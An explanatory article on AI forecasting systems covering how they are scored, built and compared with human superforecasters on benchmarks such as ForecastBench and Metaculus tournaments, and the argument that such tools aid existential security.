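# AI forecasting systems as a tool for existential security and better decisions

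## What is an AI forecaster, and why build one to reduce existential risk?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that researches a question about the future and answers with a probability. It runs on one or more large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program called a scaffold makes the models search for evidence, reason in steps and combine several forecasts into one. A handful of companies now build such systems. Some people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, want to speed up their development because they argue that people who see a danger earlier will make better decisions about it.

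After some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, the writer Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch in mid-2026 whether the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The system gave a 7% probability, as he reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Its explanation listed several things that would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work against them have failed. The project's schedule leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use before 2040. Many people will not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness. The country also does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate.

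A system from Preseen, a rival company, gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one reads the wording. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can check these numbers until 2040, and two systems that draw on similar models and the same web pages can easily make the same mistake.

### Scoring a probability

If colds do halve by 2040, that will not prove the 7% forecast wrong, since events with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. Judging a forecaster requires many resolved questions, meaning ones whose outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question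 scores 0.25, so that is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which skill can't reduce. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, the same as someone who says 50%.

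Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is easy to achieve, even with useless forecasts. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.09 and is more useful for planning a day outdoors.

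Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.10 would be poor on a set of near-certainties and excellent on a set of close elections. So researchers mostly compare forecasters on the same questions, and they need to include a forecaster whose ability people already roughly know.

### The human standard

The best-known human standard is the superforecaster, a person with a proven record of forecasting far better than most. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified the first superforecasters in his research, and successor projects have found more. The forecasting website Metaculus pays a similar group of top performers, its Pro forecasters, to set the human standard in its tournaments. It also publishes a Community Prediction, which combines all users' forecasts on a question. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out, though errors shared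 by the whole crowd remain.

Prediction markets get a probability from a crowd in another way. Traders on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance will pay 30 cents for a contract, and such purchases push the price up, so the price serves as a rough probability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched the rate at which events happened. The exceptions included some highly consequential areas, where the researchers found systematic bias, which is a problem if the purpose is to foresee catastrophes.

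Another limit of markets is that they cover only the questions that enough people want to bet on. Anyone with a different question has had to find and hire superforecasters, agree with them on exactly what the question means, wait while they research it, and then persuade colleagues that the answer deserves attention. Astral Codex Ten estimated that a human team would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lowered the cost to thousands of dollars, still with a wait of weeks. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the $8 that the question about colds cost. So an AI forecaster that was only as good as a superforecaster would still let more people ask questions, and ask them more often. A small charity could check each of its plans, and check again when the news changed.

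### The case for building them sooner

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, March 2025), a paper by two researchers at the research organisation Forethought, tries to connect forecasting with human survival. It starts from the view that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, and adds that some uses of AI could help people through it. The goal is existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The paper identifies three groups of helpful applications: tools for understanding the world, which include forecasting; tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation; and tools aimed at one particular danger, such as systems that screen for pandemic viruses.

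Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see two uses for forecasting. The first is early warning. People cope better with a new problem if they can see it coming, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt most want forecasts about new technologies and their strategic consequences. The second is to align the expectations of different parties. For example, two governments might hesitate over an agreement to slow down AI development partly because they disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If both trusted the same forecaster because of its long public record, they would at least start from the same estimate. The second use is much more demanding, because a warning only has to be accurate to be useful, while rivals also have to believe that nobody has biased the system. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that political pressure leaves different countries with AIs that give different forecasts,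 in which case the tool would reproduce their disagreement.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also argue that outsiders can make a chosen application arrive sooner. They name several ways to do this, and forecasting is a fairly good example of how each would work.

- **Data.** Developers would like to test and train forecasters on past events, but a language model has usually read about those events already. In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob suggested collecting time-stamped records of developments that leave little trace elsewhere, such as events in one small city.
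- **Evaluation.** A benchmark gives developers a target, and a score that a computer can work out also gives them a signal to train on. Forecasting is lucky here, because the world eventually supplies the answers.
- **Scaffolds.** Better search and reasoning procedures get more out of an existing model. The next model may make them obsolete, but they can still be worth building if they help during a critical period or produce data that outlasts them.
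- **Compute.** As AI takes over more research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power somebody assigns to it. Persuading AI companies and governments to favour useful applications could then matter a great deal.
- **Adoption.** A forecaster that officials find confusing, or that their privacy rules forbid, changes nothing. Better interfaces, a trusted brand and institutions that have prepared to use the tool all shorten the delay.

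Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that the most obviously profitable applications could be brought forward by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones perhaps by many months or even years. They find it hard to imagine speeding up an important application by decades. But they argue that months can be enough, because AI changes so quickly that a tool a few months behind may be far weaker, and because a small gain can reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive. For example, if software able to design dangerous viruses is twelve months away and screening able to catch orders for them is fourteen, speeding up the screening by three months would make it arrive a month before the design software.

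That example somewhat overstates the case for forecasting, because screening stops a virus directly, while a forecast only gives people time to act. If a forecaster arrives three months earlier but a ministry needs a year to respond to its warnings, the earlier arrival may not help. The paper partly addresses this in a note, which says that capabilities must come early enough for people to build further systems on top of them. But the benefit of forecasting also depends heavily on whether people are ready to act on it.

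Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on AI applications of this kind, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. One advantage of this work is that a small group can start without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology tends to need wide agreement.

### Will companies build them anyway?

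If accurate forecasts are valuable, somebody will sell them, so a donor who funds a forecasting tool may only displace an investor who would have paid for it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that such effects reduce a donor's impact but don't eliminate it. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and the extra capability could be crucial in the meantime. Donors can also choose work that markets reward poorly, or work that depends on human input and so is harder to automate later. A successful demonstration may even attract commercial investment.

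A related worry is that the next general-purpose model will do everything the specialized tool did. Vaintrob accepts that this often happens, but argues that a boost lasting only until the next generation of models could still be valuable if serious problems arrive before then. She adds that an early tool can help produce the data and research behind its successors.

By late 2026 these replies can be checked against a market, in which FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic compete on accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten, one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, and luck may have played a part, but they show that there is a financial incentive to build accurate forecasters. Alexander also estimated in November that specialised systems were only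 about six months ahead of general models. Forethought's view has moved in the same direction. *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that the appetite for investment in forecasting probably already exists, and suggests that the most useful near-term spending might go to data infrastructure, such as language models trained only on text from before a strict historical date.

For general forecasting accuracy, then, the objection seems to me-too-products at least to be right: one more donor-funded scaffold would probably add very little.

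 Donors who pay for another version of what these companies already sell will mostly duplicate work that investors would have funded.

The objection is weaker for questions on which nobody trades. No hedge fund makes money from knowing whether a treaty on AI would hold for thirty years. Companies can still move fast on such questions. After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his July post, which discussed forecasts of a policy's effects, the company added them as a feature. In November, Alexander reported that he could not find any study of how well such forecasts work. A company can sell the feature without that evidence, and a public test benefits its competitors as much as itself. Outside money still seems useful for independent tests, clean historical data and access for public officials.

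### Speeding up AI in general

The other objection is that work on any AI application may hasten the arrival of the powerful systems that people fear. Forethought replies that the effect depends on the application. Some applications, such as negotiation tools, are far from the core of AI research. They could shorten timelines by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is probably tiny. Other applications could noticeably speed up AI research. For those, one has to weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later.

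The appendix does not say which side forecasting falls on, and the answer probably depends on the method. Building a scaffold around an existing model does not change the model itself, but training a model to forecast could advance AI more broadly, because weighing evidence is a general skill and a laboratory could use good forecasts to choose its next experiments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise this problem in a note on benchmarks, where they prefer measures that encourage less spillover into other abilities. The leading laboratories already spend so much on general reasoning that forecasting research would probably add little. But someone who thinks every month of delay matters could reasonably give even a small speed-up more weight.

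### What the argument depends on

Even if both objections fail, a forecast reduces existential risk only if four further things hold.

1. The forecaster is accurate. On ordinary questions that resolve within months this now looks safe to grant: Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports no statistically significant difference between ten Pro forecasters and the ten best AI systems.
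2. It is accurate on the right questions. Those that bear on existential risk often concern distant or unprecedented events, so they supply few resolved cases to learn from or to score.
3. People trust it, and for good reasons. A public record can win over sceptics. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gave up his earlier view that AI forecasters were not close to human performance, though he also works with Preseen. Trust can go wrong in the other direction too: Forethought warns that a mediocre tool which wins early users may be hard to dislodge once better ones exist.
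4. Someone with the power to decide uses it. A forecast has practical value only if some answer it might give would change what that person does.

Alexander encountered several of these at once. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his own movement had been putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits in Astral Codex Ten that he was briefly alarmed. He then dismissed the forecasts because the question probably lay outside what these systems are good at. He may well have been right, but he also noticed that he had rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged him, just as he expected less sympathetic people to do.

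## How do AI forecasting systems work?

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues presented an early AI forecaster that they believed was the first to come near the accuracy of a human crowd. Its models are now very old, but later developers have mostly improved the individual steps, so it is still a good example to follow through one question.

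### One question, step by step

Kevin McCarthy lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives in October 2023. One test question was whether he would resign from the House by November 30.

The language model GPT-4 first wrote search queries, some directly from the question and others after splitting it into sub-questions. It used sub-questions because a direct search about an election, for example, tends to find polls and miss campaign finances or the state of the economy. The scaffold then sent the queries to two news services and collected up to ten articles for each query, all from before the date of the simulated forecast.

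Many of these articles were irrelevant, so a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rated each one's relevance from 1 to 6 based on its title and first 250 words. The scaffold discarded everything that scored 3 or less. GPT-3.5 then summarized each remaining article in at most 100 words, and the scaffold passed the 15 most relevant summaries to the forecasting models.

A forecasting model first restated the question in more detail. It listed reasons for no and for yes, rated their strength, and reached an initial judgement. Then it considered whether that judgement was overconfident and how often such things happen. One response on the McCarthy question gave an answer of 20%. Its reasons for yes included his own hints that he wanted to leave, and its reasons for no included the lack of any announcement.

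This was a poor forecast. The scaffold had found articles from November 30 showing that McCarthy had announced nothing, and a politician who has announced nothing by the last day will almost certainly not resign in time. The human crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%. McCarthy stayed past the deadline, so the Brier score was 0.04 for the model and 0.0001 for the crowd. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training, which makes chatbots more cautious, also makes them avoid extreme probabilities.

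The system's final answer was a weighted average of six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different instructions and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training. The weighting halved the influence of the forecast furthest from the median. If five forecasts are 10% and the sixth is 40%, the ordinary average is 15% and the weighted average is 12.5%.

### Training a model on its better forecasts

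Halawi and colleagues ran their system on older questions with known outcomes and collected 73,632 forecasts, each with its reasoning. They kept the forecasts that scored better than the crowd's and gave GPT-4 extra training to produce similar reasoning.

This method can reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the crowd says 80%. If the event happens, a forecast of 99% scores better than the crowd's, even though it was a worse forecast. So the researchers threw out any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to answer halfway between its own forecast and the crowd's. That left 13,253 examples, of which they could afford to use 6,000. The filtering and averaging also partly taught the model to agree with the crowd.

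The test set had 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, all from after the models' official training cutoff. The system's Brier score was 0.179, and the crowd's was 0.149. GPT-4 without search or extra training scored 0.206. Most of the system's gain over GPT-4 came from searching the news, which improved the score to 0.186, and the rest came from the extra training.

The system did relatively well when the crowd was unsure. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, though both were only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. The system also did somewhat better relative to the crowd soon after a question opened. It fell behind when the evidence became decisive, as in the McCarthy case.

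### How answers leak into a backtest

These scores come from a backtest, a test on questions whose answers are already known. Developers like backtests because a live test can take months. The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the system and inflates its score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways this happens.

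The choice of questions can give away answers in a backtest, because a backtest uses only questions that have already resolved. For example, a question from 2021 might be whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher includes it in a backtest in 2025, the answer has to be no, because a yes could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset give away the answer in a similar way. One example is whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved by early 2024 if the war had already started.

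Search engines are another source of leaks. Their date filters often use the date a page first appeared, so they can let through text added later. Even when pages haven't been edited, their ranking can leak information because it reflects what people find important now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was prominent, although it only became world-famous during the pandemic.

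The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Companies publish training cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers, but the training data can include some later information. Halawi and colleagues tested for this by asking their models about 20 major events from after the cutoff, and found no sign that the models knew about them.

The forecasting system FiveThirtyNine, or 539, showed how much these problems can matter. Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced it for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024). It was a simple scaffold that had GPT-4o search for articles, weigh the reasons on each side and check its own answer. It was 87.7% accurate on 177 past events from Metaculus, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Phan and colleagues called it superhuman, on the grounds that crowds mostly forecast better than any individual.

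539's developers had relied on a search engine's date filter to keep out later news. One of their examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Commenting on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a reader searched for an Israeli attack on Iran with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 19, 2024. The reader at first found nothing in 539's code that would have caught the problem, but later found a check for the date of the last update, which may not be reliable.

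Danny Halawi, one of the builders of the earlier system, then ran 539's code on 324 newer questions. It scored 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker who replaced McCarthy in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question, although 539's developers had assumed that the model's knowledge ended that month. Halawi's rerun was informal and cannot show how much each kind of leak contributed, but it is strong evidence that the original result did not carry over to new questions.

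Another user found that 539 gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance before 2040. No backtest is needed to see that these forecasts can't both be right, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

### FutureSearch

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* is a broader critique that covers 539 and three other papers from 2024. One of them tested a group of language models on 31 questions and declared it equivalent to a human crowd. It counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The crowd scored 0.19, so by this standard it was also equal to someone who says 50% every time, which scores 0.25. FutureSearch thought Halawi's paper was by far the best of the four, but pointed out that it called a difference of 0.02 large and then described a system 0.03 behind the crowd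 as near it.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, disclosed an interest in the matter. Much of its work would be obsolete if a simple scaffold could beat the best humans. But the criticisms are easy to check, and Halawi's rerun supports the main one.

FutureSearch's product gives a customer a probability and a researched explanation, as in the forecast about colds. It uses agents, which are language models that can choose what to search for and read next. The company's backtesting benchmark, Bench to the Future, gives agents a stored collection of web pages to search instead of the live web. This keeps them from seeing later edits, although a model may still have learned an outcome in training.

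*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach from the company. In autumn 2025, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about the following months, and other agents gathered evidence on each one while the outcomes were still unknown. The researchers saved this evidence so they could later give it to a newer model and compare forecasts fairly. Agents also resolved the questions, with an error rate of about 5%. On a subset of the questions, splitting each one into sub-questions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Halawi's system had used sub-questions only to find more articles.

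### Better search, and more of it

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater and measures how much each part of it helps. Most of the measurements use 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters.

Halawi's system wrote all its search queries before it read any results. In the AIA Forecaster, the model reads the first results and then decides what to search for next. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.1230 without search to 0.1174 with queries fixed in advance, and to 0.1140 when the model directed the search. Some earlier researchers had found that search did not help. Alur and colleagues think this was partly because the searches were weak and the prompts already contained prediction-market prices, which reflect much of the news. They blocked the main market sites in their own tests.

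Ten agents research each question separately, because a single agent can easily miss an important fact or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging their forecasts has a guaranteed benefit under the Brier score. If *m* is the average of the forecasts, *o* is the outcome and *V* is the variance of the forecasts, then

average of (*p* − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + *V*.

So the average forecast has a lower (better) Brier score than the individual forecasts have on average, by exactly their variance, *V*, whether or not the event occurs. For example, if the event occurs, forecasts of 60% and 80% have an average score of 0.10, while their average, 70%, scores 0.09. Bridgewater's score improved from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140 for the average of ten.

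One reason to combine different models is that repeated runs of a single model tend to share its mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. The forecasting company Mantic got its best experimental results by combining four models, one of which it had trained further itself.

It is harder to improve on the average by asking another model to judge the forecasts. In tests by Alur and colleagues, a model scored 0.1191 when told to pick the best of the ten forecasts, and 0.1168 when it could write its own after reading them. Both scores are worse than the plain average's, because the model paid too much attention to outliers. They improved on the average with a supervisor that looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident. This brought the score to 0.1125.

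### Recalibration

The last step corrects the model's habit of staying too close to 50%. A standard formula for this, known as Platt scaling, is

*p*′ = σ(*a* · logit(*p*) + *b*),

where *p* is the original forecast and *p*′ is the corrected one. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the result back into a probability. The number *b* moves all forecasts up or down, which is useful for a system that says yes too often. The number *a* makes forecasts more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1.

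When *b* is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power *a*. For example, 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With *a* = 1.5, these become 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%. Similarly, 20% becomes 11%, and 50% does not change.

Bridgewater used *a* = √3, about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid suspicion that it had fitted the number to the test. This improved a score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the supervisor produced. But the correction also makes wrong forecasts worse. For example, it turns 80% into 92%, which raises the penalty from 0.64 to 0.84 if the event does not happen. Whether the correction helps on balance depends on how much the model hedges. Halawi's system was already well calibrated and gained nothing from standard corrections.

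Recalibration can also make a comparison with humans unfair if only the AI's forecasts are corrected. Before recalibration, 539 scored 0.0999, which was worse than the uncorrected crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). After recalibration, it scored 0.0934. Alur and colleagues applied the formula to the superforecasters as well, and the AI still scored slightly better, even with the value of *a* that suited the superforecasters best.

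### The AIA Forecaster's results

On the ForecastBench questions, the complete system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that could easily be chance. The system did worse on a harder set of questions from 322 actively traded prediction markets, where it scored 0.1258 against 0.1106 for the market price. Combining the AI's forecasts with the market price, with about one third of the weight on the AI, gave a score of 0.106, so the AI's forecasts probably contained some information that was not in the price.

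Both of these were backtests, in which searches can leak information from after the cutoff date, and Alur and colleagues checked for this. One search for a company's shares, with a cutoff in July 2024, returned the price from July 2025 because the web page had a live price display. They estimate that 1.65% of search results contained leaks. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with many suspicious results, the score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Their detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand, so some effect may remain, but it looks small.

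Leaked information was a much bigger problem for another model in the same scaffold, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Leaks occurred in 17% of its searches and affected 57% of the questions. It appeared to be the best of all the models on the market questions, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong model.

A live test avoids these problems. In August 2025 the AIA Forecaster made forecasts on open markets, 64 of which closed by August 26. It scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111, where lower is better. Alur and colleagues accept that 64 markets are too few to show that the system was really better. The markets also all closed within two weeks of the forecasts, so the result is weak evidence about longer-range questions. Search clearly mattered, since without it the system scored 0.3609, much worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

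### Training on outcomes

Bridgewater left the underlying model unchanged, but other developers train models directly on resolved questions. The model makes many forecasts, which are scored against actual outcomes rather than the crowd's forecasts, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to better scores. After such training, Foresight-32B, a fairly small model from Lightning Rod, got a better Brier score on Metaculus questions (0.179) than an ordinary model about seven times its size (0.211). In a backtest, an open model trained by Mantic performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

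The order of the training questions can cause leakage here too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that has just learned who won an election can make a very good guess at who won the primaries. Sorting questions by date helps, but it does not give the model realistic practice at forecasting far ahead.

### What helps in live tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots. The questions are about the future, so the answers cannot leak to the bots. In the first tournaments, in 2024 and early 2025, the choice of model mattered most, and bots with a single prompt and a leading model finished in the top five.

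By autumn 2025 almost everyone used a leading model. In *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, grace_mclain (2026) concludes from 39 developers' answers that differences between scaffolds now mattered much more. The five best bots beat a simple bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress.

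The same figures give a range of roughly six to twelve months. Even that may be too high, since the top five bots in any tournament have probably had some luck, and a developer who builds an ordinary scaffold should expect less.

Metaculus also found that in autumn 2025, bots with more research sources tended to score higher. Prize winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Winners who set upper and lower limits on their probabilities tended to do better than other winners, as did those who explicitly worked out base rates.

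These are correlations, and a team with more money and skill may do all of these things but win for some other reason. In the next survey, in spring 2026, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no statistically significant link between any of them and the score. The apparent benefits of probability limits and explicit base rates had disappeared. Bots that pushed their forecasts towards the extremes tended to score lower. The most promising features were using GPT-5.4, checking similar questions or markets, and reading web pages in full, but those links could also be due to chance.

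Bridgewater's experiments are better evidence on search and averaging, because they changed one part of a system and kept the rest the same. But no such experiment measures how much simple bugs lower a system's score. One of the best open-source bots lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units, and about 150 more because it missed ten questions.

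## Are AI forecasters as accurate as the best humans?

On traditional forecasting questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as top human forecasters, at least when the questions resolve within a few months, but nobody has yet shown that they are more accurate. Alexander went further in November 2026, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on such questions.

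The evidence comes mainly from two live tests, ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments. The Metaculus results deserve more weight because the humans and AIs answer the same questions at the same time. People have argued more about ForecastBench, mostly over whether it compares AIs with humans fairly.

### How ForecastBench works

For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly gives forecasters a new round of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

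Each market question comes with the market price, or the crowd's forecast on sites without trading, from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can therefore do fairly well by repeating that figure.

ForecastBench's human standard is the median of superforecasters' forecasts from a single day. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that 39 superforecasters made these forecasts on July 21, 2024, and have not forecast for the benchmark since. They saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. The overall score gives those 57 questions the same total weight as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

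The latest AI systems have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A negative score means they did better than the market. ForecastBench does the same calculation for each AI system on the market questions that system answered. For dataset questions, the adjustment depends on how well other forecasters did.

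On market questions, ForecastBench compares the superforecasters with the markets of 2024 and the AI systems with more recent ones. The comparison is fair only if the markets have stayed about equally hard to beat. If traders with AI tools have made prices more accurate since 2024, the method makes the newer systems look worse than they are.

### From a clear human lead to likely parity

In the first ForecastBench paper, presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, superforecasters clearly beat every language model. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the best model had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

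The superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 by January 2026. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that this was about a year of AI progress, since models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over the previous year. Extending that trend, they expected parity overall in November 2026 (95% interval January 2026 to November 2027), but in June 2026 on dataset questions and August 2026 on market questions. The forecast is clearly rough, since these dates are not quite consistent. A system that matches superforecasters on both types of question also matches them on the average.

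In April the superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. On this newer scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters still had the best overall score, but four AI entries were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best of these was from the company Cassi, two were from xAI and one was from Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry had moved ahead of the superforecasters. The institute thought this was significant because market questions often need judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and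 working out base rates, which language models do very well.

Cassi's p-value for the overall comparison was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still lead by at least this much about 41% of the time by chance. So the result is not evidence that the superforecasters are better.

A small test often misses a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that AI and human forecasters are equally accurate. Ten tosses, for example, will rarely show that a coin is biased if it lands heads 60% of the time. To show equality, researchers would have to say in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then collect enough questions to rule out anything larger. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were 0.14 to 0.16, which fits a modest human lead somewhat better than equality, but this is weak evidence.

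The institute noted that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It also warned that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until that round produces results, every claim of parity on ForecastBench depends on human forecasts from July 2024.

### Good Judgment's objections

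Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied a week later. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them discuss a question and revise their answers, and it cites randomized trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

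The age of the human forecasts may not matter much in itself, since human ability probably changes slowly. But de Neufville notes that the best human forecasters now use AI for research, so a new round of human forecasts could set a higher standard. The lack of teamwork is a real weakness, but the median of 39 people is already harder to beat than a typical superforecaster. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained in 2025 that comparing a single model with a crowd was unfair.

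Good Judgment also doubts that market questions measure what the institute thinks they measure. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which has little in common with the new geopolitical risks that Good Judgment's clients ask about.

AI forecasters may also be copying market prices. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Any accurate forecaster will tend to agree with accurate prices, but a correlation this high leaves very little room for independent judgement. Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top systems also copy prices.

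Cassi's system gets some of its accuracy from market prices. Bastani and colleagues had reported in January that the system makes its own forecast, compares it with the market price and, if the two differ a lot, prompts a language model to reconsider. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' lead at the time.

Good Judgment's other evidence is a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. It was a backtest, though with controls against leakage. An AI forecaster did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 rate cut, their forecast was at 100%, the market's was in the low 90s, and the AI's fell below 90% before catching up.

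This fits an earlier *Financial Times* analysis. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, that analysis found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on these decisions in 2024 and 2025. But the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates only eight times a year, so the AI test covers few cases, all of them rate decisions.

### What a forecaster would score by copying the price

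To investigate the copying problem, Dominus calculated in August 2026 what a forecaster would score on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting the market price unchanged.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
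| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The tested models were barely more accurate than someone who always answers 50% when they weren't shown the market price. Seeing the price made them much more accurate, but copying it would have been better still. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster who copied the price those entries were shown.

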